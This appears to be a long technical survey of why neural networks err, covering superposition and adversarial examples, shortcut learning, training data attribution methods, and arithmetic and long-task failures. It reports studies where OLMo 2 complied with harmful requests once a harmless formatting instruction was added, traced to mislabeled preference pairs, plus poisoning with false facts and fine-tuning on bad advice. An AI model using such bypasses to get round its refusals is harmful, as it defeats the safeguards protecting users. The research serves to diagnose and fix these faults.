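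One proposed cause is how networks store information. A layer whose activity consists of n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that a network can represent more than n features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

In the simplest example in "Toy Models of Superposition", a small network had to store five properties of its input in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

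Overlap has a cost. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, a later layer that reads feature j from the activity h gets

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The sum is interference from other features. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a neighbour at full strength gives an absent feature a reading of 0.31 instead of 0. This rarely matters on ordinary inputs, because few features are active at once and the network can filter out small readings. But an attacker can activate many features at once. If 80 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 adds 0.8 to the target's reading.

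Elhage and colleagues attacked their small networks by changing inputs by up to 10% of the average input's size. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They pointed out that unlimited training data might not help, because superposition would still be the best solution when features are rarely present. But they were reluctant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

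Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended these experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 properties into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by varying how often each property was present, from always to 10% of the time. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples, although vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

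In a test of the reverse effect, adversarial training made the networks less vulnerable and also reduced superposition. In one comparison, features in an ordinary network interfered with each other about twice as much as those in a robust one.

Researchers cannot directly set or measure superposition in a full-sized network. Gorton and Lewis therefore measured how well sparse autoencoders could reconstruct the internal activity of ResNet18, an image classifier, since superposition should make this harder. Reconstruction was better for more robust versions of the network. A strong attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as would be expected from interference, but a weaker attack raised it only to 128.

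Gorton and Lewis say they can think of no explanation for the better reconstruction other than reduced superposition. Ilyas and colleagues' account suggests why superposition might fall. If a robust network has stopped using fragile patterns, it has fewer features to store. Reduced superposition would then be a result of dropping those patterns, not the cause of the network's robustness. The ResNet18 experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

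### Where the two accounts conflict

The accounts disagree about what an attacker adds to a photograph of a dog to make a network classify it as a cat. Ilyas and colleagues say it is a pattern that is more common in photographs of cats, while Gorton and Lewis say it is a mixture of changes to unrelated features, which together produce the classification "cat" because of how the network stores those features.

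The mislabelled images are hard to explain with the superposition account. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the changes to the images encode combinations of useful circuits, but they do not test this. If those combinations depended on an arrangement of features specific to one network, a second network should learn little about real cats from them. Their suggestion is more plausible if separately trained networks arrange their features in similar ways.

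The small networks are evidence that fragile patterns don't explain every successful attack. In the basic experiments, each input property varies independently, so none is a misleading clue to another. Attacks still succeed because the network has packed the properties into too few dimensions.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, connect the two accounts. They propose that correlations in the training data influence how a network arranges its features, and that this arrangement determines which features interfere and therefore which attacks work. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and as a complement to explanations from data.

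They tested this on small networks that compressed the input through a narrow layer and then had to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in it. The attacks they found had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to the best attack calculated from the network's weights, where 1 is a perfect match. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks were linear, and in a linear network an attack that follows the gradient should come close to the calculated optimum with or without superposition.

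Their more informative result is that the share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more similar. Networks trained on similar data develop similar arrangements, so this could also explain how a second network learns from images altered to fool the first.

Both accounts can therefore be true of the same error. The data determines which patterns are worth storing and how often they occur together, and the limited width of the network forces some of them to overlap. Even Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often each input property was present in the data.

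The accounts still differ on the main cause of errors in real image classifiers. Researchers could test them by training networks of increasing width on the same photographs. If superposition is the main cause, networks with room for all their features should become much harder to fool. If fragile patterns are the main cause, even very wide networks should remain vulnerable until someone removes those patterns from the data or trains the networks not to use them.

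### Which pattern will the network learn?

Grass and the shape of a cow both predict the label "cow", though the shape is more reliable. Listing the predictive patterns in a dataset is therefore not enough to determine which of them a network will learn. This is a serious objection to explaining errors from data alone.

In Ilyas and colleagues' training set with shifted labels, an image labelled "deer" had the visible shape of a cat and the fragile patterns of a deer, so a network could have learned the label from either. On unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, 43.7% of the second network's answers matched the fragile patterns and 16.2% matched the shape. When the researchers instead used an adversarially trained network to alter the training images, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. The network could have used shape in both cases, but it mostly did so only when the fragile patterns were weak.

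HANS provides evidence that architecture matters too. One of the four models, SPINN, received each sentence with its grammatical structure marked. It did much better than two of the others, DA and ESIM, on some of the pairs where the shortcut fails, although all three had trained on MultiNLI. That dataset must therefore have contained some evidence against the shortcut that DA and ESIM did not use. Even training runs with the same data and architecture can reach different solutions.

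Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. One well-studied example is a bias toward simple patterns. Biderman and colleagues review studies in which networks first learned how class averages differ, then how pairs of measurements vary together, and only later more complicated relationships. Early in training, the predictions of language models similarly reflect the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples, across model sizes and architectures.

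This would help explain the cow classifier. A network can detect grass largely from the average colour of a photograph, but recognising a cow requires relating many pixels to each other. If the network learns colour first, most of its training errors disappear before it learns much about shape. However, these studies concern the order in which networks learn patterns, and a network may still replace a simple pattern it learned early.

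The preference for simple patterns also does not fully explain adversarial examples. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) suggests that image classifiers mainly exploit patterns that are both simple and brittle, but brittle patterns need not be simple. A pattern is brittle if a small change can remove or reverse it, even if it depends on complicated relationships between pixels.

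A network may also merge two patterns instead of storing only one. Elhage and colleagues found that when two properties a and b tended to occur together and a small network had room for only one feature, it stored their combination, (a + b)/√2. If a stands for a cow and b for grass, the feature's value is 1.41 for a cow on grass. It is 0.71 for both a cow on a beach and an empty meadow, so this feature can't be used to distinguish them.

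Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may actually prefer patterns that occur unusually often in the training data, and only seem to prefer simple ones because nature, or the way people collect data, makes simple patterns common. If so, counts from the training data could predict much more about which shortcut a network will learn. Researchers could test this by building a dataset in which a complicated pattern occurs more often than a simple one that predicts the label equally well, and checking which pattern networks learn first.

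## Tracing an error to individual training examples

Researchers can describe a shortcut such as grass or word overlap without pointing to any particular training example. A developer with one wrong answer may want to know which examples produced it. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. It defines the contribution by a counterfactual: how would this output change if someone removed the example and trained the model again? For an output f and an example z, the contribution is

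f(model trained without z) − f(model trained with z)

Here f could be the probability that a model answers "mother" to the altered surgeon riddle. If removing a web page from the training data would make that probability fall sharply, the page contributed to the error. Measuring this directly for a million examples would take a million retrainings, so attribution methods try to estimate the effect without retraining.

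### Leaving out one of three points

Suppose a model predicts y = wx, where w is its only parameter. Its training data consists of the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), and training picks the w with the smallest sum of squared errors:

w = Σxy / Σx² = (1 + 4 + 18) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 23/14 ≈ 1.643

The model therefore predicts 1.643 at x = 1, where the value in the data is 1. Without the third point, w would be 5/5 = 1, a change of −0.643, and the error would disappear.

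To estimate this change without retraining, give the third point a weight c, which is 1 in the original training and 0 when the point is gone. For values in between,

w(c) = (5 + 18c) / (5 + 9c)

The slope of this curve is 45/(5 + 9c)², which is 45/196 ≈ 0.230 at c = 1. A first-order estimate applies this rate from c = 1 down to c = 0, which gives a change in w of −0.230, about a third of the true change.

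The estimate fails because the third point has high leverage. It lies furthest from zero, so it contributes 9 of the 14 units in Σx². The larger this sum is, the harder the fitted line is to move. As the point loses weight, the line becomes easier to move, and the slope of the curve rises to 1.8 by c = 0, but the estimate divides by 14 throughout. In least squares, dividing the estimate by 1 − h corrects it exactly, where the leverage h is the point's share of Σx². Here, −0.230 / (1 − 9/14) = −0.643.

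| Point removed | Leverage | Estimated change in w | Actual change in w |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.07 | +0.046 | +0.049 |
| (2, 2) | 0.29 | +0.184 | +0.257 |
| (3, 6) | 0.64 | −0.230 | −0.643 |

All three estimates have the right sign and rank the points correctly. In a large dataset, a single example rarely has this much leverage, but a group of examples removed together can.

### The influence function

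The same reasoning works for a model with many parameters, θ. Training minimises Σ cᵢℓᵢ(θ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i (a measure of how wrong the model is) and every weight cᵢ is 1. At the minimum, the examples' pulls on the parameters cancel out:

Σ cᵢ∇ℓᵢ(θ) = 0

If the weight of example j changes slightly, the parameters have to shift until the pulls cancel again. Differentiating the equation with respect to cⱼ gives

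∇ℓⱼ + H · dθ/dcⱼ = 0, so dθ/dcⱼ = −H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. Removing the example lowers cⱼ from 1 to 0, so the output changes by approximately

Δf ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ

This is the influence-function estimate. The gradient ∇ℓⱼ gives the direction the parameters would move if example j were removed, H⁻¹ determines how far they would move, and ∇f converts that movement into a change in the output. For the third point on the line, ∇ℓ is −6.43, H is 28 and ∇f is 1, which again gives −0.230.

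The derivation assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl and that training reached the bottom. These assumptions hold for linear regression but not for neural networks. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen et al., 2026) cites studies in which influence estimates disagreed with retraining and depended on details such as the network's depth or the order of the data.

### Approximations for large networks

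The Hessian of a network with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang applied influence functions to neural networks in 2017, and researchers have since looked for approximations that take less computation. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used one called EK-FAC to apply the method to large language models.

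EK-FAC treats each layer separately. Within a layer, the gradient at each position in the text is a product of two lists of numbers, the activity entering the layer and the error signal at its output. The method can therefore approximate the layer's Hessian with two much smaller matrices, one for each list. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full Hessian has a trillion entries and the two small matrices have a million each. Working layer by layer also lets researchers split a document's score into scores for individual tokens.

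Datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoid the Hessian by learning the answer from experiments. Researchers train thousands of models on random subsets of the data and record the output of each. They then fit a linear formula,

f(S) ≈ b + Σ_{i in S} τᵢ

where S is the subset and τᵢ is the estimated contribution of example i. This rests on real retraining, but few developers could afford to train thousands of large models.

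TRAK (Park et al., 2023) produces a similar kind of score with far fewer models. It computes a gradient for every training example, compresses each gradient with a random projection, and averages the results over several trained models.

Ley and colleagues instead changed the architecture to make attribution easier. Their network forms each prediction largely from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training passages. Attribution was about 500 times faster than with comparison methods that used the same amount of memory, and average accuracy on standard tests was within 2.5 percentage points of that of ordinary networks. The method can't explain an ordinary model's errors because it depends on the prototypes.

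### Checking the scores against retraining

Every method produces a ranked list, even if the ranking is poor, so researchers usually check it with the linear datamodeling score. They remove a random part of the training data, often 1%, and add up the attribution scores of the removed examples to predict how the model's output will change. They then retrain without those examples and measure the actual change. After repeating this for many random subsets, they compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. A score of 1 means the predictions ranked the subsets perfectly, and 0 means they did no better than guessing.

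By this measure, older methods did badly on neural networks. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports that they scored about 0.25 on an image classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B, a language model. The paper's own method scored 0.96 and 0.97, respectively.

Training is a sequence of small updates, and MAGIC applies the chain rule backwards through all of them, starting from the final output and adding up each example's effect at the steps where it appeared. This gives the exact derivative of the output with respect to each example's weight, without assuming that training reached a minimum. As with the three points, the prediction is still a straight line based on that derivative, so it becomes less accurate as researchers remove more data.

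Attributing one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and each further output takes the same amount again. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation with a method called SPELL. One backward pass can measure a weighted mixture of many outputs, so SPELL used 100 passes to estimate the attributions for 500 outputs, but with considerably lower accuracy.

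MAGIC also works poorly over long training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then tried to attribute the models' performance on problems that require adding and then multiplying to their training data. As they computed the derivative backwards through 30,518 steps, it grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step, until 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite numbers. Limiting the derivative's size kept the scores finite, but they barely predicted the effect of removing data. The scores were reliable over windows of 100 steps.

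| Training run | Method | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 1% removed | MAGIC | 0.96 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| Image classifier, 1% removed | MAGIC | 0.91 | Chen and colleagues |
| Image classifier, 1% removed | SPELL | 0.45 | Chen and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning a small language model, 1% removed | MAGIC | 0.995 | Chen and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning a small language model, 1% removed | SPELL | 0.55 | Chen and colleagues |
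| Small language model from scratch, whole run | MAGIC with limited derivatives | 0.17–0.22 | Lee and colleagues |
| Small language model from scratch, 100-step windows | MAGIC | 0.86–0.99 | Lee and colleagues |

The near-perfect scores come from short training runs and small random deletions. For the image classifier, Chen and colleagues found that MAGIC's score fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the data instead of 1%. A developer fixing an error will usually remove the highest-scoring examples, which is a harsher test of the straight-line assumption than removing the same number at random.

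### One training run or many?

The counterfactual at the start of this section is ambiguous because training is partly random. Developers set the starting weights at random and shuffle the data, so retraining on identical data gives a somewhat different model. Biderman and colleagues distinguish two questions that researchers often confuse. The first is how the output would change on average if developers reshuffled the data and retrained without the example. The second is how the example affected this particular model, given the order of its training data.

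The answers can differ because examples that a model sees later in training have more influence on it. Suppose a web page with a false claim came up in the last hour of training. That page may be the main cause of the finished model's error, but in most reshuffled runs it would come earlier and matter less. A developer deciding whether to keep the page for the next model needs to answer the first question, while someone explaining why this model made the error needs to answer the second.

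Datamodels and TRAK address the average, and MAGIC addresses the single run. Ilyas and Engstrom show why this matters for accuracy by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction f̂ into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

The last term is the variation between training runs, which no attribution method can predict from the data alone. MAGIC avoids it by holding the starting weights and the order of the data fixed during retraining. With a perfect method for single runs, one could also answer the first question by averaging over many runs, but one could not determine from the average what happened in a single run.

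Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the difference is large in practice. They scored the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and the rankings had correlations of at most 0.09. A list of the ten most influential passages in one run would therefore be informative about that run but almost useless for explaining another.

Groups of examples were more stable. The same two kinds of arithmetic text, worked examples and isolated facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", stood out in every run. When the researchers deleted all the worked examples from a later stage of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of text at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to lay out an answer.

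### Searching for matching text

A much simpler way to look for the source of an answer is to search the training text for it. OLMoTrace, a tool that Liu and colleagues released in 2025 for the open OLMo models, finds training passages that share stretches of text with a model's output word for word. (OpenAI and Anthropic have also searched training data to trace odd behaviour in their own models.)

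Lee and colleagues call this kind of search corroborative and attribution contributive. A match shows that the training data contains the text, but not that the model would have answered differently without it. For the surgeon riddle, a search would probably return many copies of the original puzzle, which would support the memorisation account without testing it. A search can also miss passages that did contribute, such as translations or paraphrases. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) distinguishes causal influence, which attribution aims to identify, from similarity of wording.

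Text matching has two practical advantages. Anyone can read the passages it finds and judge whether they support the answer. It can also find no match, which is informative when a model has invented a birthday, whereas an attribution method would still rank some document first.

### A cause found and corrected

Attribution is most convincing when correcting the training data it identifies removes the error. *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022) was an early attempt to trace errors in generated text to training examples. Gradient-based measures worked poorly, but a new method found faulty examples, and cleaning the data led to substantially fewer errors. Faulty examples can cause such errors. When *DATE-LM* (2025) added false facts to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the model gave the false answers far more often.

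*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced an unintended fault in OLMo 2, an open language model. The model refused harmful requests but complied with some of them when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The fault appeared after a training stage that used 378,341 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as accepted and the other as rejected. To create the pairs, OLMo 2's developers sampled responses from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them.

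Xiao and Aranguri used the network's internal activity to search for the cause. For each of 150 prompts, they fed a compliant response and a refusal to the model as it was before this stage, and took the difference in average activity between the two. They averaged these differences to get a direction that represented the fault. They then computed the same kind of difference for every training pair, accepted minus rejected, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences aligned with that direction.

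Many of the top-ranked pairs were mislabeled, with the response that complied with a harmful request marked as accepted and the refusal marked as rejected. Xiao and Aranguri removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped their labels, and retrained the model after each change. The model trained on the original data complied with 7.63% of the test requests.

| Pairs changed | Removed, ranked by internal activity | Removed, ranked by gradients | Removed at random | Swapped, ranked by internal activity | Swapped at random |
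|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.13% | 3.75% | 6.78% | 6.38% | 7.68% |
| 12,000 | 3.30% | 3.10% | 8.18% | 6.33% | 5.16% |
| 30,000 | 2.86% | 5.78% | 6.67% | 1.66% | 4.96% |

Removing 30,000 pairs cut the fault by 63%, and swapping their labels cut it by 78%. This is good evidence that the mislabelled pairs caused much of the problem. The 78% reduction may not be due entirely to the choice of pairs, however, because swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs also reduced compliance, to 4.96%. Swapping so many labels also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test, from 72.5% to about 68%. The published margins of error cover variation between prompts but not between training runs, so some of the differences in the table may be chance.

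The strongest repair used an observable quantity. Xiao and Aranguri noticed that certain source models had written an unusually large share of the accepted responses in the suspicious pairs. Removing all the data from four such models reduced compliance to 1.17%. They found the cause by examining internal activity, but they could describe it and remove most of it by recording which model had written each response.

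Similarity of internal activity may be less reliable when the data comes from an unfamiliar domain, such as mathematics problems. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that simple filtering by this similarity sometimes failed completely to identify harmful examples in such data.

In other cases, no small set of examples is responsible for the error. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which it gave harmful answers to about 45% of a broader set of test questions. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random fifth made little difference. The influence scores therefore distinguished more harmful examples from less harmful ones, even though the researchers retrained with new starting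 weights and reshuffled data. But most of the harmful answers remained, because the other examples had much the same effect. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice was enough to produce the harmful behavior.

### When the scores point to the wrong documents

Attribution methods can also rank the documents that taught a fact far below irrelevant ones. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. Only the documents written for these facts could have taught them to the model, so the researchers knew the correct answer for each attribution.

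With one document per function, TRAK recovered the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per function, it found fewer than 10% of them. Adding documents that copied the format of the test question but described irrelevant functions reduced this to almost none. EK-FAC's recovery rate fell less, from 70% to 45%, as the number of documents grew. In another task, where the model learned rules for sorting objects, a standard gradient score ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 a document that taught the relevant rule. A developer who trusted this ranking would inspect and delete the wrong documents.

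BM25, a search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, did well throughout. It had an advantage in this test because every function had a unique name. On other benchmarks it has sometimes beaten gradient methods and sometimes lost to them.

Yu and colleagues traced the failure to the loss that these methods differentiate. The standard loss for a token with probability p is −log p. Its gradient equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. If the model has learned a token so well that p = 0.99, the standard gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The token that states the fact therefore contributes very little, and averaging over the whole document obscures that contribution with irrelevant words. In the setting with 50 documents and misleading extras, switching to the log-odds loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring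 tokens raised the share of correct documents from 1% to 100% for one simple method.

An attribution method that fails to find the documents stating a fact is not always wrong under the counterfactual definition. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them should change little, so a low score may be correct. Documents in the format of the question may also help the model answer it. Yu and colleagues' retraining test therefore gives better evidence. On a separate benchmark, they removed the documents that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. Accuracy on the facts fell by 8% with TRAK's standard scores and by 40% with the log-odds loss, so the standard scores had missed many documents that the answers depended on.

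Better gradients do not solve the problem of repeated facts. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which the model succeeds only if it has seen either group 1 or 2 and either group 3 or 4. This could happen if a question required two facts, one found in groups 1 and 2 and the other in groups 3 and 4. Removing any single group changes nothing, so each has a contribution of zero. Removing groups 1 and 2 together makes the model fail, an effect that no sum of individual scores can represent.

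The surgeon riddle may be an extreme case. If the training text contains thousands of copies of it, removing any one would hardly affect the answer, so each copy's contribution would be close to zero. Together, the copies could still be why the model answers "mother". The number of copies explains such an error better than a ranking of them by contribution.

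## Why models fail at arithmetic and other long step-by-step tasks

Counting how often an answer appears in the training data can explain why a model recites it from memory. It is less clear how training text could explain a mistake in multiplication, because a model that had learned the procedure could multiply numbers it had never seen together. Different researchers have attributed such mistakes to the training data, the computation inside the trained network, or the transformer architecture. Their explanations are easier to compare because they have often studied the same tasks and sometimes the same models.

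### Common numbers and familiar fragments

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on a public dataset called the Pile. They gave it two worked examples and then asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" The first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. They counted how often each first number occurs in the Pile, then compared the model's accuracy on the most common tenth of these numbers and the rarest tenth.

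GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on common numbers than on rare ones. For addition, it got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points. It did over 20 points better at multiplying 24 than at multiplying 23. Even the less common numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, so they are not rare in the way that an obscure person's birthday is. The gap for multiplication rose to 89.9 points when frequency was measured by how often the first number occurs close to the correct answer, although some of that may be because models produce probable answers more easily.

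The gap disappeared on the simplest task, converting decades to years, which only requires putting a zero at the end of the number. With 16 examples in the prompt, GPT-J got every conversion right.

Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim. Common numbers are often round or have many factors, so they may be easier to multiply for reasons unrelated to their frequency. To rule this out, researchers would have to change how often particular numbers occur in the training text and retrain the model.

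*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined how often the steps of a solution, rather than its numbers, appeared in the training data. A model that has never seen 7 × 49 may still have seen parts of the solution in other problems. To do this multiplication on paper, one works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes down the 3, carries the 6 and adds it to 7 × 4 = 28, which gives 343. The study broke each solution into steps like these and checked how often every intermediate result occurred in the training data together with the steps leading to it.

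"Faith and Fate" fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems in order to have training data that could be searched. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Neither training on written-out solutions nor a much longer training run, which cost $50,000, solved this.

Dziri and colleagues found that fragments of the model's correct solutions occurred significantly more often in the training data than fragments of its wrong ones. They conclude that the model was probably matching fragments rather than applying a general procedure. But they took the fragments from the model's own solutions, and a miscalculated step should have no match among correct training solutions. Wrong solutions would therefore have fewer matches even if the model had followed a general procedure and made one mistake. A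 fairer comparison would use fragments of the correct solution to each problem, whether or not the model solved it.

There is better evidence of shortcuts in the answers that were partly right. Dziri and colleagues measured how much some input digits X reveal about an output digit Y:

[H(Y) − H(Y | X)] / H(Y)

H is entropy, so the value is 1 if X determines Y and 0 if X gives no information about Y. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so its value is 1. The first digit of the product is also closely related to the first digits of the two numbers. The models had learned both patterns, so they could get the first and last digits of an answer right without doing the full multiplication.

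The answers did not always come from the written steps. On problems with a four-digit and a two-digit number, 82.3% of the correct answers came with a worked solution that contained at least one mistake.

### Partial rules instead of an algorithm

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines the internal procedure that four models, including GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, use for arithmetic. The models had to answer problems such as "226 − 68 =" in a single token, without writing out any steps.

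Activation patching identified the components of Llama 3 8B that mattered for arithmetic. When everything else was ablated, the correct answer kept 96% of its score on average. The model formed the answer in the second half of its layers, where about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each of the four arithmetic operations.

Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One raised the scores of answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction fell in that range. Others responded to a property of the inputs, such as whether the first number was even. None of these rules alone identifies 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but each adds a little to that answer's score, and together they make it the most probable. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which differs from both the procedure that children learn at school and a table of memorised answers.

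They matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind. Ablating all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems where that rule applied by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. This is good evidence that the rules contribute to correct answers.

The evidence about wrong answers is much weaker. The researchers compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more rule neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, which doesn't support the idea that the model fails when too few rules apply. The neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was only slightly lower for those problems. The researchers had also located the circuit using only problems the model got right.

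GPT-J uses partial rules for arithmetic, and it is also more accurate on numbers that are common in its training data, the Pile. These findings may be connected, because the model had more examples from which to learn good rules for common numbers. Researchers could test this by checking whether the neurons that implement the rules contribute less to the correct answer when a number is rare in the Pile. If so, the model would make more errors on rare numbers because it learned weaker rules for them.

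### Do reasoning models collapse?

Newer models write out their reasoning, so they do not have to produce a long calculation in one step. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that researchers can make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take at least 1,023.

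Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better than versions of the same models without reasoning. On larger ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the point of failure they began to write less, even though they were well below the token limit. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. The researchers describe this as a collapse and conclude that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

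Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that much of the collapse came from the design of the tests. His clearest objection concerns a river-crossing puzzle that has no solution for six or more pairs of people when the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and counted every answer as a failure. Those results provide no evidence about reasoning, but the objection does not affect the other three puzzles.

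Lawsen argues that models stop early on the Tower of Hanoi because the list of moves is long, not because they don't know how to continue. When he asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. He acknowledges that he ran too few trials to draw a strong statistical conclusion. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have memorised it, and writing it doesn't show that they could work through the moves themselves.

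A shortage of tokens can't be the whole explanation. Lawsen estimates that 64,000 tokens are enough to list the moves for about 12 disks, but most of the models failed before nine. He suggests that the models misjudge how much they can write.

Small random slips could also look like a collapse. Suppose a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, however long the puzzle is. It would then complete 77% of puzzles with eight disks (255 moves), 36% with ten disks and 2% with 12 disks (4,095 moves). Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so accuracy drops steeply as disks are added, even though the model's accuracy per move stays the same. This calculation assumes that the slips are independent, as does a similar argument by Dziri and colleagues. It also doesn't explain why the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles.

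### A formula based on noise in attention

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, also attribute these failures to small errors, but they think the errors add up instead of occurring independently. When a model adds two long numbers, each step requires only one digit from each number and a carry. An attention layer should ignore everything else, but it may give the irrelevant digits a little weight. Longer numbers have more irrelevant digits, and their combined effect can eventually change the output.

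The theory applies to tasks that have one correct output, use a small set of tokens, such as digits, and depend on only a few of those tokens at each step. It makes four assumptions.

1. On a given task and prompt, the language model behaves like a small transformer. Its weights differ slightly from those of an ideal transformer that never makes a mistake on the task.
2. Before choosing each token, the two small networks have slightly different internal activity. The model chooses a wrong token when the size of this difference exceeds a threshold, τ.
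3. The largest such difference during an answer is a combination of errors in q separate directions. Each error follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of v.
4. The variance grows with the square of the task's length c, so that v = σ²c², where σ does not depend on length.

The fourth assumption depends on how the errors combine. Suppose each of 100 irrelevant digits contributes an error of size 0.01. If the errors have random signs, the size of their sum is typically about 0.1, because many cancel. If they all have the same sign, it is 1. Raju and Netrapalli argue that the second case is plausible because the same few digits keep recurring, so the network repeats the same mistake.

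An answer is correct if the q squared errors add up to less than τ². If r = qσ²/τ², the probability of this is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where a is accuracy and

γ(s, y) = ∫₀^y t^(s−1) e^(−t) dt

Γ(s) is the same integral taken to infinity, so a always lies between 0 and 1. Roughly, r determines how long a task can get before accuracy falls, and q determines how steeply it falls. Raju and Netrapalli interpret r as a rate of noise per token and q as the number of plausible wrong tokens.

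The formula is simplest when q = 2. Γ(1) is then 1 and γ(1, y) is 1 − e^(−y), so

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001 and a length of 100, rc² is 1 and accuracy is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. The table compares this curve with one for independent errors, where every step has the same chance of failing. Setting that chance to about 0.46% makes the two curves agree at a length of 100.

| Length | Errors that build up (q = 2, r = 0.0001) | Independent errors |
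|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

On short tasks, errors that stay below the threshold have no effect, because the model still writes the correct digit. Accuracy therefore starts near 100% and then falls quickly, much as in the puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues studied. On very long tasks the fall is slower than for independent errors. Accuracy becomes proportional to 1/c^q, so with q = 2, doubling the length divides it by four. (The main text of the paper gives an exponent twice as large, but the derivation in its appendix gives this one.)

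### Eight tasks and one clear failure

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, with reasoning switched on. They used 203,019 prompts, usually 200 for each model at each length, and could automatically read the answers to 200,335 of them. They then fitted r and q to each model's results on each task.

In the table below, the first number in each cell is the length 1/√r, and the number in brackets is q. At that length, the fitted accuracy has dropped to between 55% and 73%, depending on q.

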